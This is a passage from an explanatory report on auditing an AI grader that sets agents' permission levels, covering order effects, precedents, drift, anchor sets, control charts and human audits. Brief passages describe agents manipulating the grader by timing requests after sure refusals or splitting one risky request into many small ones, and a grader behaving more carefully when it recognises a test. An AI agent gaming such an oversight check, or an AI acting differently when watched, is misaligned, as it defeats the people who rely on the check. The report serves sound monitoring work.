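Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, disputed this after examining the data, collecting another 227 decisions and interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually go last. Those prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. If a session began with prisoners who had lawyers and ended with those who didn't, its success rate would fall by 20 points even if the judge never tired. This is a serious flaw in the original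 study, but it can't explain the whole fall from 65% to almost nothing.

Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, considers the reply inconclusive because Danziger and colleagues did not report whether the control made the decline smaller, and they used data from only five of the 50 days to show that cases weren't grouped by prison.

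Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, found that the share of favourable rulings could fall during a session even if the cases came in random order. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires or makes mistakes, but who won't start a case that would run past the end of the session. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable. The judge leaves the longer cases until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings there. The simulated share fell about as steeply as the real one.

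Glöckner's simulated judge has to guess how long a case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say the real judges knew nothing about upcoming cases, but their graph left out the last 5% of cases. When Glöckner also left out the last 5% and let each ruling correlate slightly with the one before, the success rate fell by roughly 15% even when the simulated judge couldn't foresee how long a case would take.

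Two of the original authors have since studied the same boards again using a new dataset. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*) analysed 804 rulings, including those at the ends of sessions, and found that the success rate fell from about 60% to around 30%. They conclude that the presence of a lawyer doesn't explain the decline, and they found little sign that judges aimed for a fixed session length. Some of the effect may well be real, but it is probably much smaller than the first study suggested. Chatziathanasiou objects in particular to citing "hungry judges" as a reason to bring AI into the courts.

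The dispute would have been much shorter if someone had shuffled the cases. An AI auditor can usually shuffle them, and should do so before calling any pattern an order effect. The auditor should also fix the end of each batch in advance and keep every case. Suppose a company's system closes each batch at a set text length and moves any request that doesn't fit to the next batch. If long, well-documented requests succeed more often, the grant rate will fall towards the end of each batch for the reason Glöckner gave, and the fall could be mistaken for fatigue in the AI.

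### Position bias in pairs of answers

Early research on order effects in AI judges focused on pairs of answers. Several studies in 2023 and 2024 found that a model's preference depended partly on which answer came first, an effect called position bias. A common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, as Buyl and colleagues did.

Position bias now varies a lot between models. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that only one of the models it tested had a consistent order bias. But when the prompt mentioned that a reader had endorsed one of the texts, every model's judgments shifted towards that text on every task.

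Shuffling the options has become routine. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) randomises the order of the two options in every pair and logs the random seed so others can reproduce it. A permission grader normally sees one request and a list of levels, so a similar check would be to list the levels from 4 down to 0 in half the runs.

### Thirty proposals in one batch

Grading many requests in one conversation saves money because the company sends the instructions only once, but each decision can then influence the next. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) tested this with three fairly small models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model read 30 research proposals in a single context and accepted or rejected them one after another. It did this 200 times, each time with the proposals in a new random order.

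Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Part of this gap may have the same cause as in the balanced loan sessions, because every batch contained the same 30 proposals. Imagine a perfectly steady judge that always accepts the same 21. After an acceptance, 20 of the other 29 are acceptable, or 69%. After a rejection it is 21 of 29, or 72%. That alone produces a gap of more than 3 points. Li and Ding don't treat the raw gap as proof, and they fit a model that gives each proposal its own quality. In its simplest form, the model is:

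chance of acceptance = σ(θ + β × previous + γ × first + u)

As in the formula for principle priority, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- **Case quality (θ).** This is how acceptable the judge finds the proposal itself, apart from its surroundings. A θ of 0 means a 50% chance when the other terms are zero.
- **Previous decision (β).** "Previous" is 1 if the judge has just accepted a proposal and 0 otherwise. A negative β means that an acceptance makes the next one less likely.
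- **First position (γ).** "First" is 1 for the opening proposal, which has no predecessor, and 0 for the rest.
- **Batch strictness (u).** This number varies randomly from batch to batch, but is the same for all 30 proposals in a batch. It is negative when the judge is being strict.

For Gemini, β was −0.529 and γ was −0.528, and u had a standard deviation of about 0.67. Take a proposal with a θ of 1. After a rejection in an average batch, its chance is σ(1), or 73%. After an acceptance, it is σ(1 − 0.529) = σ(0.471), or 62%. In a batch one standard deviation stricter than average, u is −0.67 and all the chances fall:

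| Place in the batch | Average batch | Strict batch |
|---|---|---|
| After a rejection | 73% | 58% |
| After an acceptance | 62% | 45% |
| First | 62% | 45% |

The same β has little effect on clear cases. With a θ of 4, the chance is 98% after a rejection and 97% after an acceptance. Umpires also showed a much larger order effect on borderline pitches than on obvious ones. A permission audit that uses only easy requests would probably miss an order effect.

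Earlier decisions affected the other two models for longer, so Li and Ding gave them a separate β for each of the last three decisions. In all three models, accepting one proposal made acceptance of the next less likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a large positive γ. In a simulation based on its results, the first proposal in a batch of six equally good ones had a 91% chance of acceptance and the second only 42%. From the third on, the chance stayed slightly above 50%.

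GPT-5.4-mini's strictness varied a great deal from batch to batch, with u having a standard deviation of about 1.08. A proposal with a θ of 1 that follows several rejections would have an 89% chance of approval in a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average, and a 48% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. This is occasion noise that affects a whole batch at once. A request's result in one batch is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in another, even if its position and neighbours stay the same.

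Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches from each judge to check the model's predictions. Of 36 observed rates, such as how often an acceptance followed a rejection, 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The model describes these judges well on this task, but an auditor would have to refit it for a permission grader.

### What averaging can hide

The usual way to handle order effects is to shuffle the cases many times and average the results, which works well for ranking. Over many shuffles, each case has much the same mix of positions, neighbours and strict batches, so a better case gets a higher average. Li and Ding prove that the best case will eventually rank first, provided it isn't almost tied with the runner-up.

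Comparing groups is riskier. Suppose two teams each submit two requests, and the average θ is 2 for both teams. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the order and batch terms:

| Team | θ of its requests | Chance of a grant | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 4 | 50% and 98% | 74% |
| B | 2 and 2 | 88% and 88% | 88% |

Team B appears 14 points better, although the two teams' requests have the same average quality. This happens because σ flattens out near 100%, so Team A's strong request gains only 10 points over Team B's requests, while its weak one loses 38. More shuffling makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't shrink the gap.

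In one simulation, Li and Ding compared two groups with the same average quality but different spreads. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raised one in 18% of trials with 30 batches and 55% of trials with 150 batches. A standard test based on the fitted model had a false alarm rate close to 5%.

They also tried both approaches on a real question: which of two statistical methods finds more meaningful links between technical terms? An earlier human evaluation had favoured one method. After 160 batches, simple averages of Gemini's judgments favoured the other, with a very small p-value, while the fitted model gave no clear answer. The fitted model's result seems right, because Gemini had accepted 86% of the links and barely distinguished between the methods.

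The simple averages, 74% and 88%, correctly show how often each team gets what it asks for. But it would be misleading to conclude from them that Team A's requests are worse on average, or that the AI is biased against Team A. Li and Ding's results apply only to yes-or-no decisions, and although they suggest models that could handle scores, the mathematics would have to be redone for a scale from 0 to 4.

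### Balanced orders

With few cases and few batches, random shuffling can be uneven by chance. One request might come first three times and another never. A Williams square is a set of orders that prevents this. For four requests, A to D, it looks like this:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

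Each request appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. For example, D follows B in the first batch, A in the second and C in the third. A square like this exists for any even number of requests, and it needs as many batches as there are requests.

In Li and Ding's simulations with six cases, the square helped simple averaging pick the best case 1 to 3 percentage points more often for a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, whose first position was unusual. It made no detectable difference for a judge like Gemini. The square doesn't fix the problem with comparing groups. It balances only immediate neighbours, so it may not fully balance the effects on a judge influenced by cases before the previous one. It is worth using for a small test because it requires nothing extra. With 30 or more requests, random shuffling and a fitted model are probably enough.

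### History that should count

Some of what happened earlier is relevant. If the user wrote "you can delete the old snapshots" an hour ago, the AI should take that into account. It should also notice if an agent submits forty separate requests to delete one snapshot each, because together they amount to the request that deserved a 2, even though any one of them might deserve a 4.

One way to tell whether an earlier event influences a decision legitimately is to ask whether it could be recorded in the request's file as a fact relevant under the policy. "The user approved this deletion at 10:15" and "this agent has already deleted 39 snapshots today" both qualify, but "the last six requests from other teams all got a 4" does not.

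Precedents are harder to classify because treating like cases alike is a good reason to look at past decisions, but a past decision may have been wrong. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with refund and insurance requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave AI models a written policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases, then changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of the past cases.

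In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game because an update had removed its advertised co-op mode. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six runs when three past cases were recorded as denials, and in all six when only those three decisions were changed to approvals.

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by about 42 percentage points across 65 requests under nine policies. In a separate experiment, the effect was 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but only 9 when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Giving more weight to closer precedents is sensible, but the models also followed records that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, so one bad grant in a company's archive could lead to more bad grants.

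The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When shown past cases without their decisions, DeepSeek approved a request 26 percentage points less often next to three cases that deserved approval than next to three that deserved denial. This looks like the sequential contrast effect that Chen and colleagues couldn't exclude for judges. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators thought should be approved, so the model wasn't just correcting its own mistakes. Yao and colleagues leave open another explanation, that the comparison made it clearer what the request lacked.

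An earlier grade may also influence how the same request is graded later. If an agent revises a refused request and submits it again, the new grade should depend on the new version. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) has a useful test for this, in which the judge sees the answer alone, then with a note that it is a revision, and finally with that note and the earlier score. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the score from the effect of knowing there was an earlier version.

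### A test for order effects

An auditor can test a grader in three steps, using mostly borderline requests:

1. **Alone.** Grade each request many times in a fresh context, with nothing before it except the instructions and any history that should count. This gives a baseline and shows how much the grade varies by chance.
2. **In shuffled batches.** Put the same requests in batches, in random orders chosen beforehand. Compare each request with its own baseline, and check whether its grade depends on its position or on the grade before it.
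3. **After planted runs.** Put the request after a series of clear grants, and in other runs after a series of clear refusals. The difference shows how far a streak can move a decision, including streaks too rare to appear often in random orders.

Yao and colleagues ran a small version of the third step, in which DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 27 points to a rise of 5. This is weak evidence either way. The test had 128 decisions per condition, and an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference around a 50% grant rate requires roughly 390 independent decisions per condition.

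A planted run changes both what the AI has read and what it has decided. To separate the two, the auditor can keep the earlier requests the same and edit only the recorded grades, as Yao and colleagues did with precedents. Including runs with unrelated text of the same length also helps, because a long context may change the grades by itself.

To check that the AI still uses relevant history, the auditor can vary a planted run and a user's authorisation at the same time. Suppose the policy gives the snapshot request a 2, or a 3 if the user has explicitly approved the deletion. A sound grader would produce this:

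| Planted run | User approved the deletion | User did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten grants to other agents | 3 | 2 |
| Ten refusals to other agents | 3 | 2 |

The values should differ from column to column but not from row to row. If every cell is 2, the AI shows no order effect, but it has ignored the user.

Order effects also matter more if agents can choose when to submit their requests. If a refusal makes the next grant more likely, as with the three judges Li and Ding tested, an agent could improve its chances on an important request by sending one that is sure to be refused just before it. Testing cases in random order won't reveal whether agents are doing this, so the auditor should also check the live log for what they submit just before borderline requests.

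The test has to match the way the company uses the AI. If every live request gets a fresh context, earlier grades can't influence later ones through the conversation, and a batch test would audit a different configuration. If a grader shows order effects in batches, the simplest fix is to give each request a fresh context. The company then pays to process the instructions with every request, and it has to supply the user's authorisations and the agent's recent actions each time, because the AI will no longer have seen them.

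## How can drift be told apart from a changing caseload?

In January, the company's AI lets agents act without prior approval (levels 3 and 4) on 42% of their requests. By June the figure is 34%. A manager looking at the dashboard would probably conclude that the AI has become stricter, and might ask someone to loosen its instructions. That could be a mistake, because a grant rate depends on the requests as well as on the grader. Several things can move it:

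- The provider replaces the model, sometimes behind an unchanged name.
- Someone at the company edits the grader's instructions.
- The grader looks up its own past decisions, and that archive grows. Yao and colleagues found that recorded decisions can sway a model even when they are wrong.
- The software around the model changes. If it counts an unreadable answer as a refusal, a new model that formats its answers differently will seem stricter.
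- The agents ask for different things.

Only the last of these is a change in caseload. The others can all change the standard, whether or not anyone meant them to.

### Splitting the rate by type of request

Suppose the AI grants 50% of routine requests and 10% of risky ones. In January, 80% of requests are routine, so the overall rate is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

By June, the agents do more work on live systems, and only 60% of their requests are routine:

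0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

The rate has fallen by 8 points, but the AI treats each type of request exactly as it did before.

Drift is harder to notice when a change in the caseload cancels out its effect on the overall rate. Suppose that by June the AI grants 60% of routine requests and 15% of risky ones. It has become more lenient with both types, but with June's mix, the dashboard shows an overall rate of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 15% = 42%, the same as in January.

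To separate the two effects, the auditor holds one thing fixed and changes the other. For this second case, the four combinations are:

| | January's requests | June's requests |
|---|---|---|
| January's standard | 42% | 34% |
| June's standard | 51% | 42% |

Each column compares the two standards on the same requests, and the grant rate is 8 or 9 percentage points higher under June's standard. Each row compares the two caseloads under the same standard, and the grant rate is 8 or 9 points lower for June's requests. The company observed only the 42% in the top left and the 42% in the bottom right. The auditor can calculate the other two rates by combining one month's grant rates with the other month's mix of requests.

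Splitting requests by category works only if the categories capture the differences in risk. If June's routine requests are riskier than January's in some way that nobody recorded, the AI will appear stricter even though only the requests changed. The company should also sort requests with fixed code. If the AI decides what counts as risky, a new model can put the same kind of request in a different category, and a change in standard will look like a change in caseload.

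A changed standard can also change the caseload. If the AI starts refusing requests for outside email and agents stop making them, the share of risky requests falls and the overall approval rate recovers, even though the agents can do less than before.

### Grading the same cases again

Replaying the same requests avoids the need for categories. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes doing this with an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases, at companies that use an AI judge to score their product's answers. When the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. People label the anchor cases before monitoring starts, and the current judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals among the live cases. The anchor cases and their labels never change, so a worse product can't affect its scores on them.

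The same reasoning applies to permissions. If the live grant rate falls while the anchor grades hold steady, the requests have probably changed. The grader has probably become stricter if the anchor grades fall too.

Comparing the same cases in pairs is also much more sensitive than comparing weekly rates. Suppose the AI grants 30% of 200 fresh requests one week and 35% of another 200 the next. Even with no change in the standard or the general caseload, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time, because some weeks happen to bring easier requests.

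Now suppose the same 5-point rise appears in 200 anchors graded in both weeks. A change in the mix of easy and hard cases can't explain it, because both weeks had the same cases. Suppose 14 anchors went from refusal to grant, 4 went the other way, and 182 stayed the same. If only chance variation between runs were at work, the 18 switches should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time.

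Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this advantage with student essays. AI models graded 977 Brazilian essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the panel included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of model | Shift in the average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
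| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |

Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both models detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its students' scores drop by 133 points even if they wrote just as well. Adjusting each version's scores with 100 human-graded essays removed almost all of that false decline.

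### Choosing anchors

An anchor set needs both requests that should be granted and requests that should be refused. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of how much hosted models can change, tested GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between the March and June 2023 versions. The June version called nearly every number composite, and half of them were. It would have scored almost 100% on a set of only composites. Similarly, a permission grader that has started refusing everything would do very well on a set of only dangerous requests.

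Most anchors should be borderline cases, because their grades move first, and most should come from real requests. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer AI judges on research proposals, using 48 anchors, half of them picked for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on these anchors, but by only 0.11 on a larger pool chosen without regard to flaws, a difference that could have been due to chance. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the anchors instead understated the difference: GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. Anchors are useful for detecting a change, but its size should be measured on ordinary requests.

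The right number depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 for a judge that is working normally, while Li needed 200 to detect a subtle change reliably.

If the grader consults past decisions, the auditor should run the anchors with the current archive. A test with an empty archive would miss any drift caused by accumulated precedents. But the system must not save the anchor grades, or each one will become a precedent the next time the same anchor is run.

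### How anchors fail

Anchors can leak into training data. A model that has learned the expected grades will look steady on the anchors even if its standard changes on other cases. Zhang and Yang took proposals from conference submissions and asked their judges for the titles. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. Recognition doesn't prove that a proposal was in the training data, since a model may work out the title from the text. A company's private requests are less exposed than conference papers, but the company sends them to the model's provider every time it runs the test, so it should check what the contract lets the provider do with them.

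Anchor sets also become outdated. A set from January contains no requests involving a payment system that the company installed in May. Li points out that people's standard can move too, in which case disagreement with the old labels no longer shows that the judge has drifted. The company can replace part of the set every few months, but it should run the outgoing and incoming anchors side by side for a while so that the change in cases isn't mistaken for a change in standard.

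A grader may also recognise an anchor as a test, perhaps because the request mentions a project that closed last year, and treat it more carefully than a live request. Updating names and dates helps, provided the auditor checks that the edits alone don't change the grade. People can also grade a few fresh requests each week. If the AI keeps agreeing with them on the anchors but agrees less and less on fresh requests, the anchors no longer show how it grades live requests.

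### Three ways a new model can change the grades

People often assume that newer judges are stricter. Zhang and Yang tested this on three pairs of models and found no such rule. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. They also argue that the average is often the wrong thing to look at, because a new version can change the grades in three ways that need different remedies:

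| Change | What it would look like in a permission grader | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nearly every request gets a higher grade than before | Adjust the grades |
| Order | Deletions get higher grades and outside email gets lower ones | Regrade the cases, or keep the old model |
| Resolution | Almost everything gets a 2 | Do not use the new model |

Gemma showed a change of order. The newer version was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Both shifts were large, but they mostly cancelled out, so the average score changed little. Mistral Small 3.2 lost its resolution and gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and the flaws it listed separated sound proposals from bad ones, so someone who read only the explanations would have thought it was working well.

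Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 anchor gradings before switching models. The auditor first checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking has changed, and finally whether all the scores have shifted up or down. The second check requires rerunning each version on its own, because grades vary even when the model stays the same. When each Qwen version picked the top 30% of proposals, 37% of the picks differed, but only 12 percentage points of that exceeded the difference between reruns of the same version.

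Adjusting the grades is a limited remedy. In Sunkavalli's study, correcting each judge's average with 100 human-graded essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Adjustment is even cruder on a scale from 0 to 4, because if half of the requests that used to get a 2 now get a 3, it is impossible to know from the grade alone which 3s to lower.

### Does a better model change the measurement?

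Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, seem at first to have found much less change. They tested eight AI judges: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On three of the four datasets, the judges chose the better of two answers. These three datasets contained 419, 894 and 1,997 usable pairs.

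Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next larger or newer model in its family using McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Three steps in each of two families, across three datasets, made 18 tests, and only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both came from the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, which raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on one dataset and by less on another. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a reliable difference, and the largest gap among them was 2.2 percentage points.

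The MiniMax releases may still have differed in their individual verdicts. If a new version corrects ten of the old one's mistakes and makes ten new ones, its accuracy stays the same and McNemar's test detects no difference, although 20 verdicts have changed. A judge that sets a level can also become stricter or more lenient overall, which a judge that picks the better of two answers cannot. A company changing its permission grader should therefore compare the old and new grades as well as their accuracy.

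The stronger judges were less sensitive to answer order. Swapping the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, the newest model tested.

Yang and colleagues also warn about the surrounding software. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated before deciding, and some verdicts changed a great deal. But the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first answer, and it didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can now tell how much of the change came from the debate. A permission system should log the model's raw answer and whether the software could read it, along with the final grade.

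### Drift in human raters

Testing organisations have dealt with drift in human scorers for decades. *An exploration of automated narrative analysis via machine learning* describes rater drift as a gradual shift in how a scorer understands a concept, which makes their scores more lenient or severe. It recommends training a model on expert scores because the model won't drift or get tired. This holds if the model's weights and surroundings stay fixed, but a company that rents a model from a provider doesn't control either.

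*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed 315 trained practitioners who rated people's problems on a set of scales. They rated cases with known correct scores at certification and again one and three years later. For the behaviour scale, the average correlation with the correct scores was 0.953 at certification, 0.885 after a year and 0.945 after three years. For the total score, it was 0.990, 0.989 and 0.986. Steady agreement on the total score can therefore hide a change on one scale, just as a steady grant rate can hide a change in one of its parts.

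Only 193 practitioners had results at three years, so part of the recovery may reflect which practitioners stayed. Correlation also can't detect a uniform change in strictness. Sunkavalli's AI judges all had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, but the scores of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average.

The engineers who set a company's reference grades can also drift. The company could check for this by having them regrade a few old cases each year without seeing their earlier grades.

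### Control charts and cumulative sums

Anchors work best for detecting sudden changes, such as a switch to a new model. To detect slow changes, or changes that affect only live requests, an auditor can also plot the weekly grant rate on a control chart, a graph with limits that the rate should rarely cross by chance.

Suppose the AI grades 200 fresh requests a week and the expected grant rate is 30%. The standard error of one week's rate is:

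√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) = 3.24 percentage points

The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the expected rate, here about 20% and 40%. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, if nothing changes, about one point in 370 falls outside them, or one every seven years on a weekly chart.

The limits are too wide to catch a modest shift quickly. If the true rate rises to 35%, each week has only about an 8% chance of crossing the upper limit, so an alarm takes about 12 weeks on average. Adding alarm rules to the chart shortens the wait, but JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, warns that this greatly increases false alarms.

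A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead of judging each week separately. It starts at zero and follows this rule:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + z − k)

Here, z is the week's deviation from the expected rate, measured in standard errors. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the chart signals when S passes a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, five weeks at an average of 35% might go like this:

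| Week | Grant rate | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.54 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.16 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 34% | 1.23 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 36% | 1.85 | 5.22 |

Every week's rate is well inside the limits of 20% and 40%, but the sum passes 5 in the fifth week. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects a fall. SAS, another maker of statistics software, explains that the designer chooses h and k so that the average time to an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. With the settings above, the two sums together give a false alarm about once in 465 weeks and take between five and six weeks on average to detect a shift to 35%.

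Neither chart shows why the rate moved. In the example with routine and risky requests, both would raise an alarm as the mix changed. The auditor can fix this by recalculating the expected rate each week from that week's mix, or by keeping a separate chart for each type of request. The expected rate also has to be accurate. With k at 0.5, the sum allows for a constant deviation of about 1.6 points, but if the true rate was 33% all along, the chart will eventually raise an alarm even though the rate hasn't changed.

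The calculation also assumes that requests are independent. If one agent submits 60 nearly identical requests in a week, the grant rate will vary more than the formula predicts. The auditor could count them as one request, or use data from past weeks to estimate the normal variation.

### The cost of looking often

A limit that gives one false alarm in 370 points suits a weekly chart, but a dashboard that plots a new point every hour would give one about every 15 days. Significance tests have the same problem when repeated. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 runs on independent data.

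Li measured false alarms in 60 simulated streams in which the judge never changed. A common monitoring method, which repeats a 5% test whenever a new anchor score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams. An anytime-valid test did so in 3%. This kind of test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often people check the results or when they stop.

One way to build such a test is through betting. Suppose January's configuration granted 30% of the anchors, and the system now draws anchors at random for regrading. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 1.35 after each grant and by 0.85 after each refusal. If the grant rate is still 30%, the average multiplier is:

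0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 1

If the AI hasn't drifted, the bets are fair and the auditor can't expect to make a profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the AI now grants half the anchors, the money will typically pass $20 after about 45 draws. Li's version bets on the gap between the judge's score and the human label, runs separate bets for leniency and harshness, and adjusts the stakes using past results.

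The test also has to detect drift quickly enough. In Li's main experiment, a real change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash made the scores slightly more generous. The test detected the change in all 60 streams with 200 anchors and a regrading after every fifth live item, but in only 4 with 50 anchors and a regrading after every twentieth. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 50 of 60 streams with the larger set.

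Anchors that detect a change slowly can also lead the system to misidentify its cause. When Li simulated a harsher judge and used the smaller anchor set, the monitor on live scores usually raised an alarm long before the anchors did, and in 48 of 60 streams the system attributed the change to the product. A company that reads too few anchors could likewise blame its agents for a change in the grader.

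### Random human audits

Anchors show whether the AI has changed, but the company may also want to know how often people agree with its live grades, and to check that figure at any time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for this.

Each case has a known chance of going to a human auditor, and that chance is never zero. The system can pick doubtful cases more often and correct for this afterwards by dividing by the chance of selection. Suppose the AI grades 900 easy requests and 100 borderline ones. People audit 5% of the easy ones and disagree with one grade, and they audit half of the borderline ones and disagree with ten. They disagreed with 11 of the 95 grades they saw, or about 12%. But the one easy case stands for 20, and each borderline case stands for two:

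1 ÷ 0.05 + 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 disagreements in 1,000 requests, or 4%

Gao and colleagues reduce the uncertainty further by using AI outputs to predict the human answer for every case, including those nobody audits. They then use a betting argument like Li's to turn the results into a range for the true rate. With the stated confidence, the range contains the true rate at every moment, so the company can stop auditing as soon as the range is narrow enough. This guarantee comes from choosing the audited cases at random, so it holds however biased the AI judges are. Poor judges only make the range shrink more slowly.

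In one test, Gao and colleagues estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. They needed about 870 human labels to get a range 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. In their simulations, auditing the cases on which several AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than auditing at random. It worked better to use earlier audits to estimate where the human answer was hardest to predict, and to focus on those cases.

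The method solves the problem of repeated looking, but it doesn't detect drift. It assumes that the mix of cases and the AI's behaviour stay the same, and that human labels contain no errors. Gao and colleagues leave changes over time to future work. If the AI's agreement with people falls from 95% to 85% halfway through the year, there is no single true rate for the method to estimate.

A company could start a new range whenever it changes the configuration and keep separate ranges for routine and risky requests. If the ranges before and after a change don't overlap, the company can conclude that agreement has changed. With two 97.5% ranges, the chance of reaching that conclusion wrongly is at most 5%, provided the other assumptions hold within each period. A slow drift between two logged changes would violate those assumptions, so the company also needs its anchors.

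### When drift is wanted

Some changes in the standard are corrections. Suppose the company learns in April that its second backup is reliable and decides that requests to delete backed-up snapshots should get a 3 instead of a 2. The grades on those anchors should then rise, and an alarm that treated the rise as a fault would be as unhelpful as one that missed real drift.

A change log can separate the two if the company writes the entry before it makes the change. The entry should record the date, the exact edit, the reason, who approved it, and which anchors should move in which direction. Suppose the company predicts that 12 of its 200 anchors will rise. After the edit, 11 of them do, but so do nine others, most of them about payments. If those nine rarely move when the old configuration is rerun, the edit had an effect that nobody approved.

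Writing the prediction afterwards would defeat its purpose, because people can explain almost any movement once they have seen it. The company should also keep the old reference grades when it sets new ones. If it revises the reference grades on the same day as the instructions, the AI's measured accuracy may rise only because those grades changed.

Small corrections to the standard can add up too. People who wait for approvals complain more often than people whose requests go through, so most edits may loosen the standard. Each edit could be sensible, properly logged and too small to raise an alarm. Comparing each new version with the first, not just the previous one, would show how far the standard has moved in total.

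When the grades on the anchors change and the log has no entry that explains it, the auditor can look for the cause by restoring one part of the old configuration at a time. If restoring last month's archive of precedents brings back the old grades, the archive caused the change. If the old grades don't return even after the auditor has restored the instructions, archive and software, the provider has probably changed the model. This method requires the company to save copies of everything it controls. It can't save a rented model, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study when the provider restricted it. The company should therefore grade the anchors several times with each model while it still has access.

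## How often does the AI grant too much or too little?

To measure how often the AI grants too much or too little, an auditor compares its grades with reference grades and counts the errors in each direction. This comparison is needed even if the AI passes every test for drift, because anchors only show whether its standard has changed, and it may have been too generous from the start.

### A table of errors

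Suppose the company's engineers set reference grades for 200 past requests, and the AI grades the same 200. In the table, the rows are the reference grades and the columns are the AI's grades.

| Reference grade | AI: 0 | AI: 1 | AI: 2 | AI: 3 | AI: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 7 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 47 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 40 | 1 | 50 |
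| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 34 | 40 |

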